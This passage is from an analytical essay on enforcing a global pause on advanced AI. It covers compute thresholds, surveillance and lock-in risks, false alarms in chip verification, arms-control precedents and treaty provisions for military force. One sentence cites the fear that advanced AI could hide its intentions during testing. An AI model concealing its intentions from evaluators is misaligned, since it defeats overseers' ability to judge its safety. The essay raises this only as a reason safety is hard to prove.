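| 10 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 1 | 1 kW | A single machine, finished in about 50 days |

To hold AI at today's level, a regime would have to lower its compute limits every year. If the limits stayed fixed, the compute needed to train a model at today's level would fall below MIRI's 10^24 FLOP ban threshold after a little over four years, and below the 10^22 FLOP monitoring threshold after about eight and a half. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep without monitoring, could complete a 10^22 FLOP run in under three weeks.

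A lower compute limit would require controlling small machines sooner. MIRI's proposed ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, one hundredth of the compute used for the run in the table. Within about five years, a single H100 could train a model as capable as 10^24 FLOP can produce today, and do it in four months. Anyone trying to hold AI to that level would then have to worry about individual chips.

Cheaper hardware makes this worse. Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher discussed earlier) points out in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, the same trend would bring the price back to its old level in seven to ten years. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026), the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the cost of answering a fixed set of hard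 questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. His figure mainly concerns running AI models, so it should not replace the training figures in the table. It still matters for enforcement, because lower running costs make it easier to use a forbidden model after obtaining a copy.

None of this has to happen if research stops, which is why Scher and colleagues want to ban that research. They warn that if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them may be impossible and would be wrong to attempt. The ban would involve watching a few tens of thousands of specialists, and is meant to spare everyone else from surveillance.

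Surveillance would have to work very well, because a single secret discovery could make the limits on compute obsolete before anyone noticed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Ten-year extrapolations could also overstate how fast the compute requirement will fall, since a cap on compute would slow that fall if many efficiency gains depend on scale. The table's projections are reasonable for the next few years but only a rough warning about the next ten.

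### From chip registry to permanent rule

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would happen if anyone could make a highly destructive weapon, such as a nuclear bomb built from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, civilisation could survive only by stopping nearly all of them in advance. Deterrence would fail against people who do not care about punishment, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal from circulation. Bostrom concludes that governments would need "preventive policing", meaning enough surveillance to intercept almost anyone who begins preparing an attack.

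Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what this might involve. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom does not recommend building it, and he leaves open whether the protection would be worth the danger.

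If people could train a catastrophic AI on a home computer, enforcers would have to look everywhere, as in his example. But while few people want to blow up a city, many might train a powerful AI for profit or out of curiosity. Fines and prison sentences would deter some of them, but the authorities would have far more people to deter.

Even a very intrusive system is not automatically a permanent tyranny. Several more things have to happen.

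The monitoring must widen as the threshold shrinks, and Hanson expects regulators to end up covering most software and hardware. There is also political pressure to widen it. Once officials have records of who owns computing power and how they use it, tax authorities, police forces and intelligence agencies will ask for access. A change in the rules can then turn a narrow system into a broad one without new equipment.

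Enforcing a slowdown also requires concentrated control. Matthew Barnett draws a comparison with tax havens, which persist because a small country can profit by not cooperating with the others. The gains from defecting on an AI ban could be far larger, so he thinks a long ban would probably need something close to a world government. He also thinks that creating one might require war against countries that refused to join. MIRI's draft agreement puts an executive council in charge, initially made up of the United States and China. As rivals, they would at least have reasons to object to each other's abuses, unless each agreed to ignore what the other did at home.

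The people in control must then use the system against their opponents. They could accuse an opposition party of running illegal computations, cut off a newspaper's data centre, or use the monitoring of researchers to find out who was talking to foreigners. It would be enough for later leaders to inherit the equipment and face weak courts, even if the rulers who set up the controls never planned a dictatorship.

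The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian states have been vulnerable partly because their people and even their leaders could see that freer countries were doing better. A single world government would remove that comparison, along with any place to flee or foreign army to fear. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years and lasts for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He admitted that these numbers involve guesswork. The gap between them is more informative than any single estimate, because it shows how heavily his worry depends on rival states disappearing.

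Finally, the regime must survive changes of leader, economic failure and officials who stop believing in it. Bostrom calls a world government a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the rulers could forbid the experiments that might show people a better way to live. This is lock-in, a condition that is practically impossible to reverse. AI could help the regime last by replacing officials and soldiers who might refuse orders.

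The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

*P*(lock-in) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

Suppose, for illustration, that the monitoring has a 50 per cent chance of widening, that control then has a 20 per cent chance of becoming concentrated, and that each of the last three steps has a 30 per cent chance. The combined probability is about 0.27 per cent. Doubling every figure raises it to 8.6 per cent, which is 32 times as high. People who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore reach very different conclusions about the hazard, and there is hardly any data to settle their disagreement. As with Taiwan, only the risk that the slowdown adds counts as an enforcement hazard.

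A reader commenting on Matthew Barnett's essay made a good objection to the inference that a pause risks a police state because a very long pause would need one. The commenter argued that people and governments would almost certainly prefer to end the pause if the only alternative were a police state. The commenter also considered global totalitarianism extremely unlikely and thought a pause would raise its probability only slightly. Barnett replied that about 26 per cent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, so this kind of government is not unusual.

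Both have a point, but they describe different stages. Voters would probably reject Bostrom's neck tags if someone proposed them tomorrow, but they might accept a chip registry, then controls on home computers after an accident, then the monitoring of programmers. Barnett's figure shows that harsh governments are common, but not whether one could rule the world. The commenter's objection is strongest for a pause of a few years, which would end long before enforcement reached people's homes.

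### A ban that never ends

A slowdown could also become permanent without a dictator. Bostrom lists a permanent ban among the ways a pause could do harm. Such a ban would be a catastrophe only if most of humanity's potential depends on superintelligence.

Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date, though not necessarily permanent ones, would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He describes three ways these could arise. Legislators might openly ban the technology, as many countries have banned human cloning. Governments might extend a temporary measure, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a permanent phase-out. Or regulators might keep tightening safety requirements until nobody could meet them, which he thinks is roughly what happened to new nuclear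 plants in the United States.

One of the main fears about advanced AI is that it could hide its intentions during testing. Developers may therefore be unable for decades to prove that a model is safe, which makes an extension of the halt more likely. MIRI's draft does not require proof, but it sets several possible conditions for lifting the halt: a years-long record of solved alignment problems, agreement among experts, strong protection against misuse, and perhaps also progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. Each condition is sensible, but together they give almost anyone who benefits from the ban a reason to say that it is too early to end it.

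Hanson goes further in *This Time Is Always Different* (2026), saying that he knows of no case in which a committee blocked a major change until it seemed good and then allowed it, and that such bodies have typically blocked change indefinitely. This is too strong, because Matthew Barnett's own list of moratoriums includes two that ended. Scientists voluntarily paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 and replaced the pause with safety guidelines within two years, and an American pause on gain-of-function research that began in 2014 also ended. These cases show that people can stop work on a technology, learn something and start again. But they involved small research communities with an obvious interest in resuming work, so they are better evidence about short pauses than about a global treaty.

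In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on an investment boom, that a pause would break the boom's momentum, and that afterwards only slow hardware improvements would push AI forward. This seems plausible for the first few years after a pause. But it does not explain why investors would stay away forever from a technology that could make them rich, and supporters of a slowdown want slower progress anyway.

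Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of AI development not restarting for an extremely long time is low, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters say, future people will notice and can decide to build it. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let others put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

Her argument works well if people remain free to change their minds, but much less well if a government has taken control, since rulers who benefit from the ban could suppress demands to lift it. A permanent ban also has to defeat every attempt to evade it. Evasion becomes easier as hardware and algorithms improve, so enforcement must keep getting stricter unless governments stop that progress too. The two kinds of lock-in are therefore most likely to occur together. Matthew Barnett also imagines a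 milder route, in which people living under a stable world government come to see technological standstill as natural, but he doesn't consider this particularly plausible.

### Nuclear controls, traceable chips and unrestrained AI

Supporters of a slowdown often point out that governments have controlled nuclear materials for decades by counting uranium and inspecting reactors, without watching everyone. Bostrom explains that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Because these materials are scarce, inspectors can monitor them instead of people. Chips are scarce in a similar way at present.

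The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not work very well. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The article gives more credit to American promises to defend allies. This does not weaken the claim at issue here, that arms control is compatible with freedom, but an AI ban may have to meet a higher standard. The world has survived four extra nuclear powers, but if a single superintelligence could be catastrophic, an AI ban that failed even once might be useless. Enforcers trying to prevent every violation would want more intrusive powers than nuclear inspectors have.

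A stronger reply for the next few years is that chips can be traced. Officials would watch a few factories, some thousands of buildings and a registry of machines. Outsiders can already identify the owners of more than three-quarters of the chips without inspections or legal powers. A regime that tracked chips used for large-scale AI and ended after two or three years would need very little information about ordinary citizens.

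MIRI accepts that governments could misuse centralised computing, monitored training and lists of researchers, but argues that the present course is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeys its owners and give unrivalled power to between one and ten people. Under a treaty, limited legal authority, transparency and control by several countries could reduce the risk of abuse. It is harder to see what would restrain those few individuals.

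AI is already changing what governments can do with the information they collect. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, describes a dispute between Anthropic and the American Department of War. Anthropic's contract restricted the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without human intervention. The department wanted looser terms. When Anthropic refused to drop either limit, the department cancelled the contract and designated Claude a supply chain risk. The dispute shows that even without a slowdown, officials may fight hard to remove a limit on mass surveillance, though it does not prove that the department planned to conduct it.

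A slowdown would not take existing AI surveillance tools away from governments. Under MIRI's draft, they could keep running current models, which can already transcribe calls and search through video. The halt would prevent more capable surveillance AI, but governments would still have today's models, along with new powers over computing. Whether the halt makes tyranny more or less likely overall depends on how much further improvement in AI would add to a government's power, which nobody has measured.

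If the ceiling reaches consumer hardware, the comparison with nuclear materials fails, because the dangerous ingredient would no longer be scarce. Tracing chips would fail too, since the world has over a billion personal computers and inspectors could not put them all in monitored buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten are cautiously optimistic about tracking new chips, but they leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis.

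If consumer computers could reach the limit set on AI, enforcing that limit would require surveillance of homes. Unrestrained AI could still produce a tyranny, but that risk would no longer favour the slowdown so clearly. Governments could keep consumer machines from reaching the limit by suppressing research, but they would then have to police what scientists write and discuss. They could also raise the limit as the hardware needed to reach it became too common to monitor. AI would then no longer be held at a fixed level, but governments could avoid searching people's computers.

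## False alarms and spirals of suspicion

Monitoring on this scale will sometimes produce false alarms, in which a government wrongly accuses a rival of violating the agreement. A false alarm can end a slowdown that was working, and at worst the accuser may use force against a project that does not exist.

Most signs of a violation also have innocent explanations. A rise in a data centre's power use could come from forbidden training or from heavier use of a chatbot, and a chip missing from the registry may be stolen, broken or badly recorded. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a similar difficulty with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, where states might disguise weapons production as peaceful work, so an honest factory can look much like a dishonest one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that some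 anomalies in technical checks will have legitimate causes, and that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies will sometimes provide only suggestive evidence.

### Why most alarms could be wrong

When violations are rare, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one site in 1,000 breaks the rules, and that a check catches 90 per cent of violators but also flags 1 per cent of honest sites. Among 10,000 sites, 10 are violators, and the check flags 9 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 honest sites. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is therefore

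9 / (9 + 99.9) ≈ 8 per cent.

Inspectors who treated every flag as proof would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

A second check with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It would flag 8.1 of the 9 guilty sites but only about 1 of the 100 honest ones, so the probability that a site failing both checks is guilty is 8.1 / (8.1 + 1), or about 89 per cent. But 19 per cent of violators would pass at least one check and escape.

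These results depend heavily on how common cheating is. The next table keeps the same error rates and changes only the share of sites that cheat.

| Share of sites that violate | Chance of guilt after one flag | Chance of guilt after two independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 45% |

Nobody knows the true share, because no such agreement has existed. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for NIPP, an American defence policy institute, claim that Beijing favours arms control on AI partly because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys. Someone who agreed might start from the first row and consider a single flag close to proof. A Chinese official who knew the site was innocent would see the accusation as a pretext.

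Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If an honest country has 1,000 sites, one round of the first check would wrongly flag about ten of them. Requiring a site to fail a second, independent check as well cuts the chance of any false alarm to about 10 per cent per round. But with a round every month, there would still be a 70 per cent chance that at least one site failed both checks within a year.

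In practice, two checks are seldom fully independent. An unusual but permitted kind of work may produce misleading readings on every sensor whose designers did not anticipate it. Two intelligence agencies may rely on the same informant, and analysts who know that a site has failed one test may judge the next result more harshly. Suppose that a site wrongly flagged by the first check has a 10 per cent chance, rather than 1 per cent, of being wrongly flagged by the second. Only 45 per cent of sites flagged twice would then be guilty. If the chance is 50 per cent, the figure falls to 14 per cent, little better than after a single check.

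Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff. A violator who gets past one layer may still be caught by another, but adding layers can also produce more false alarms. If each layer wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest sites and inspectors acted on any single flag, they would wrongly suspect almost 6 per cent of honest sites. If they acted only when all six layers flagged a site, false alarms would almost disappear. However, if each layer caught 90 per cent of violators, all six would flag only 53 per cent of them.

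### False alarms from a chip monitor

Some error rates are now available for real detectors. In the November preprint *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip. The operator declares what the chip will do, and software learns the pattern of current during that work. It then flags any five-second reading that differs too much from that pattern. The declared work was generating text with a small language model, reading prompts and sitting idle.

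In a day of recordings set aside for testing, the software wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of readings while the chip was generating text and 0.1 per cent while it was idle. At 720 separate readings an hour, that is about four wrong flags an hour for a busy chip and fewer than one for an idle chip. Kimpson therefore used a monitor that raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive readings were suspicious. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work and still detected all 188 episodes of forbidden training in the test, with a median delay of three seconds.

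Requiring several flags before raising an alarm worked well for text generation because the mistakes there were isolated. In all the text-generation recordings, the software wrongly flagged 5 of 850 readings, each the first in its run. The one false alarm came from an idle chip, where the mistakes seem to have clustered. If they had been independent, three wrong flags in a group of five would have occurred about once in 100 million groups, and the monitor examined only about 30,000. The monitor started a new five-second reading every second, so one brief disturbance could affect several readings in a row.

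A single alarm is too little data to establish a reliable rate. The test included less than half an hour of honest text generation, which caused no alarms, but a true rate of up to about six an hour would be consistent with that result. At one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 chips would generate about 27,000 alarms a day. This figure is extrapolated crudely from one chip and a small model, but even one false alarm per chip per year would mean 27 a day at such a site.

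Kimpson's results also show that different detectors can make the same mistake. Reading prompts loads a chip differently from generating text. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the examples of declared work, the software flagged every measurement of it. So did a classifier fitted to separately recorded examples and one of two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp, while the other flagged only 2.4 per cent. An inspector who checked the three failing detectors against each other would see all three flag an innocent operator.

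Even ordinary work can look different from one day to the next. When Kimpson tested a simpler version of the check, trained on a few minutes of one recording, it flagged 29 per cent of readings of the same kind of work on other days as suspicious. Recording examples over several days reduces these false alarms but gives inspectors more to do before monitoring can begin.

An alarm from this system means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm was on almost constantly during ordinary, undeclared non-AI computing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake in the declaration.

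### How suspicion can produce a real violation

An investigation can clear an honest party only if the investigators get access. Suppose a monitor flags a Chinese data centre doing permitted work for the military. The United States asks to see its records and code. China refuses, because they would reveal what its armed forces use AI for and might help someone sabotage the site. American officials cannot tell that this is the reason, so they take the refusal as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make it a formal rule to presume guilt from a refusal, following the practice in nuclear non-proliferation.

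A refusal to allow access is weaker evidence of guilt when honest parties often refuse too. Suppose there is an 8 per cent chance that the party running a flagged site is guilty, and that guilty parties refuse access 90 per cent of the time. If honest parties refuse 60 per cent of the time to protect their secrets, a refusal raises the probability of guilt only to about 12 per cent. If the accuser assumes that honest parties refuse only 5 per cent of the time, the same refusal raises it to about 60 per cent. An accuser who underestimates the other side's fear of espionage can therefore mistake weak evidence of guilt for strong evidence.

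If a faulty reading leads one government to accuse another of a violation, the accuser may start to hedge. It could stockpile chips, prepare a large training run to begin at short notice, or delay inspections of its own sites. The accused government knows it was innocent, so it may conclude that the accusation was an excuse for these preparations and begin its own. Each can then cite the other's behaviour as evidence that it was right to be suspicious. Eventually one of them may commit a real violation by starting a forbidden training run because it fears the other will do so first.

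This outcome is avoidable. The accused could open the site, the accuser could accept a less intrusive form of proof, or a standing commission of experts could settle the question before either government made it public. But each option requires a way to establish the facts without revealing too much other information.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control in general is the security risk created by inspections. States often say they cannot limit their weapons because a rival might cheat in secret. The rival could remove that fear by letting inspectors see enough of its territory, but this access may also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit. If inspectors need more access than the rival can safely allow, the two states cannot reach an agreement, even if both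 would be better off with one.

In their model, one state monitors another that might secretly build weapons. Without inspections, an agreement is possible only if the second state expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it expects to gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

*S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the second state would be if it acquired the weapons than if the agreement collapsed. One period of secret work costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. The chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded is τ, and δ is the discount factor, as before.

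Suppose, with invented values, that δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, *k* = 0.02, *S* = 1 and *G* = 3. The monitoring state must then have at least a 20 per cent chance of detecting an attempt to cheat in each period. If *G*, the value of successful cheating, doubles, as it might with superintelligence, the required chance rises to 53 per cent. Katzke and Futerman would reply that a race to superintelligence is also extremely dangerous for both sides, so avoiding it is worth more. If *S* doubles too, the required chance falls back to 21 per cent.

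Spies might have a 20 per cent chance of detecting a violation, but a 53 per cent chance would probably require inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors could also recruit informants, help organise a coup or gather information for air strikes. If such activities give the monitoring state a large enough advantage, it will do better by breaking the agreement than by keeping it.

In the model, monitors can miss a violation but never report one that did not happen. False alarms would make agreements harder to sustain. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, and the parties abandoned the agreement at the first alarm, an agreement that every party honoured would have only a 29 per cent chance of lasting two years. The parties would do better to investigate first, but a thorough investigation requires still more access.

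Coe and Vaynman find evidence of the trade-off in several periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces because it feared exposing their weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany stayed militarily weaker. The most successful arms limits of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also restricted weapons that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory.

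One of those Cold War negotiations concerned almost exactly the problem of false alarms. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The negotiations failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

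Daley applies this history to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare all large training runs. He worries that solving one part of the problem could worsen another. For example, better analytical software would help inspectors find undeclared runs, but would also let them infer more secrets from the same records. If governments limited what inspectors could see, domestic opponents of the agreement could use the remaining uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks.

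Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they expect a superintelligence project to stand out from other AI work. They draw on Vaynman and Volpe's argument that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian uses and the technology is not widespread in the economy and the armed forces. Governments could protect some secrets by keeping the project's training computers separate from those that run military AI. But where companies and armed forces already share data centres, they would have to move some of that work before inspectors arrived.

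### False accusations in earlier arms control

On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty a year earlier. American intelligence agencies had also seen activity at the site that might have been preparation for a test, and officials in Washington suspected a secret explosion. Seismologists located the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres away, and in November the CIA accepted that it was not a nuclear test. The tremor and the activity were unrelated, though they had seemed to confirm each other. Scientists resolved the question without an inspection because seismic stations in several countries had recorded the event.

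The United States has also falsely accused China. In 1993, it claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied this and, after weeks of confrontation, agreed to a search in a Saudi port with American experts present. The inspectors found none of the chemicals, but the US government declined to apologise. The inspection ended the crisis but left much resentment in China. Chinese officials might expect similar treatment if an American monitor flagged one of their data centres.

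In 1998, American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri, which would have broken a 1994 agreement to freeze its plutonium programme. North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit, but after months of negotiation it let an American team enter in May 1999. The team found empty tunnels that were unsuitable for a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant. The visit preserved the agreement for a few more years, but clearing one site had not shown that the whole country was complying. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of a separate effort to enrich uranium, and North Korea did show American visitors an enrichment plant in 2010.

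Inspections in Iraq failed to prevent a war. Iraq had hidden real weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, so its later denials were hard to believe. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. A list of former weapons sites could be used as a list of targets, and inspectors wanted to enter buildings connected with Saddam's personal security. Iraqi leaders also had reason to doubt that sanctions would end even if they cooperated. Because of the obstruction, inspectors could not sufficiently assure the world that the programmes had ended, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

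Lack of access does not fully explain the war. Inspectors returned in late 2002 and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and later searches found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Leaders who were already almost certain that Iraq was cheating could take a clean inspection as evidence of good concealment. Intelligence reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories seemed to support each other, but much of the information in them came from one defector, who later admitted lying.

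Four well-known cases cannot show how often false accusations lead to conflict, because accusations that officials resolve quietly attract little attention. Inspection was most useful when the question was narrow and the accuser was willing to accept the answer. The searchers on the *Yinhe* only had to open containers, and the team at Kumchang-ri could see that the tunnels were empty. But a suspected data centre would be full of chips whether or not its operator had broken the rules, and inspectors would need to find out what the chips had been used for weeks earlier.

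### What negotiators expect

American officials who have dealt with China on AI expect suspicion from the start. At talks in Geneva in 2024, Chinese delegates dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries still agreed later that year to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

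Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation in Geneva, gives a similar account in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He says the Chinese side sought geopolitical advantage and did not take the risks seriously. Since then, he has seen more concern among Chinese researchers and more open discussion of safety by China's leaders. But he thinks Beijing may also see a chance to promote its own models while Americans argue about slowing down. These accounts come from only one side, and Chinese negotiators might describe the talks very differently.

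Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI risk company Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms control negotiators and concluded that the United States and China will not reach an AI treaty on the present course. Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi into direct talks instead. But he says no technology today could confirm with confidence that China had stopped development. If he is right, the two leaders would negotiate in an emergency without a reliable way to check each other's claims.

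The United States and China are already accusing each other of bad faith. Shortly before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese AI companies of systematically extracting data from American competitors. China's commerce ministry defended the practice as normal in the industry. Chinese state media denounced Amodei's call for a slowdown as a ploy to delay China's AI development. The Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that such accusations appeared to have reduced the scope for agreement.

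The AI dialogue and incident channel the two governments announced after that visit have no verification or enforcement mechanisms, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. Officials could still use the channel to ask for an explanation before making a public accusation, but neither side would have to open a data centre to prove its explanation was true.

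### Inspectors compared with spies alone

Supporters of an agreement can reply that suspicion may be worse without one. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the time satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful, the United States was already expanding its own missile force. Governments in an AI race would also spy on each other, but without an agreement they would have no right to enter a suspicious site. Inspectors corrected the false alarms that intelligence agencies had raised about the *Yinhe* and Kumchang-ri.

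Inspections also don't have to remove all doubt. An accuser that is 62 per cent sure of a violation still sees a 38 per cent chance that the accused is complying. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs require only a one in nine chance, so the accuser would have reason to keep complying while it investigated. But the earlier example of preventive war required a 47 per cent chance for peace, so the same suspicion could make an attack look worthwhile.

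Nobody appears to have compared how often false alarms would occur under an inspected halt and in an unrestricted race. A halt would probably produce more, because it would put sensors on large numbers of chips and turn an odd reading into a possible breach, whereas in a race a large training run breaks no agreement. But the number of alarms matters less than how many become crises. An agreement that produces ten times as many alarms still causes fewer crises if inspections make each alarm less than a tenth as likely to become one.

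That seems achievable for minor anomalies, which an operator could often explain by producing records or rerunning the work. It is much harder at secret military sites, where the owner has the strongest reasons to refuse access and the accuser has the most to fear from being wrong.

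## Using force against a forbidden AI project

Once a government believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is building a forbidden AI system, it has to decide how far to go to stop the project. Arms control treaties usually don't mention the use of force, but some of the best-known advocates of an AI ban have explicitly included it in their proposals because they think nobody would respect a ban that its members would not fight to enforce.

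### What advocates of a ban have proposed

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 article for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. If intelligence indicated that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, member countries should fear a war less than a breach of the halt, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They would not have to wait for forbidden training to begin. He also wanted nuclear-armed members to declare that they would accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

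Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, and Vice headlined its report *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky's replies appear in a forum post, *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*. He said he meant conventional strikes and supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He would accept the risk that the country under attack might retaliate with nuclear weapons. He conceded that most treaties bind only their members and that attacking a non-member would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

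Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) applies the idea to North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. He argues that if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, diplomats should tell it to shut the site down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for it, but he would support the strike despite that risk.

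Yudkowsky and Soares turned the proposal into treaty language to accompany their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, would allow only members to own chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Its *Article XII*, "Protective Actions", covers the use of force, including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware.

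The draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 has almost the same article. Scher and colleagues explain that they made the threat explicit because deterrence is central to the agreement and because written rules can limit abuse. Any member could use force if it had "credible evidence" that a state or other group was developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or was about to. Force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort except in emergencies. The attacker would publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and could not use the operation to seize territory or change a regime. Members would agree not to retaliate against a measured action.

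A member would not need anyone's permission to attack, and the executive council, initially the United States and China, would review the action only afterwards. In the version on the book's website, the council would also report its findings to a conference of all members, but MIRI's draft omits that step. Members would not have to join an attack on an outsider, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains, but they would have to assist reasonable measures against it or at least not impede them.

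The draft defines any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. A company that secretly trained a translation model using slightly more than 10^24 FLOP would therefore meet the first condition for an attack, whatever it intended. Whether it was protected would then depend on how strictly the attacker applied the other conditions, which require force to be necessary, proportionate and, outside emergencies, a last resort.

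### From a complaint to sanctions

Under MIRI's procedure, a member that suspects another of a violation first notifies it. The suspect must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, the council can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

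This could work well against a small country. It is much weaker between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because the council acts only by consensus. If either accused the other, the accused country could veto both the inspection and the finding of guilt. The accuser would then have to drop the matter or act alone, in which case each side would claim that the agreement supported it.

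Time is the other difficulty. A site with 100,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need

10^24 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 25,000 seconds,

or about seven hours, to reach MIRI's ban threshold. A 10^26 FLOP run would take about 29 days. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in 2006, and the agreement limiting that programme came in 2015. Sanctions might deter a violation or punish one, but they would rarely interrupt a training run already under way. A government watching such a run could call it an emergency, and MIRI's draft would then let it skip straight to force.

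Scher and colleagues acknowledge that because their agreement lets countries keep their existing chips, a state that broke the agreement might finish a forbidden project before anyone could stop it. They estimate that if governments instead dismantled the chips and the chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would leave far more time for sanctions to work. They chose the more permissive design partly to preserve safe uses of today's AI, but it means leaders might have only weeks to decide whether to go to war.

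Sanctions can also bring on the confrontation they are meant to avoid. A country that expects air strikes to follow may hurry to finish its model, move its chips underground or spread them among ordinary businesses. If an embargo is steadily weakening the country, it also has the motive for preventive war that Japan had in 1941.

### Sabotage and seizure

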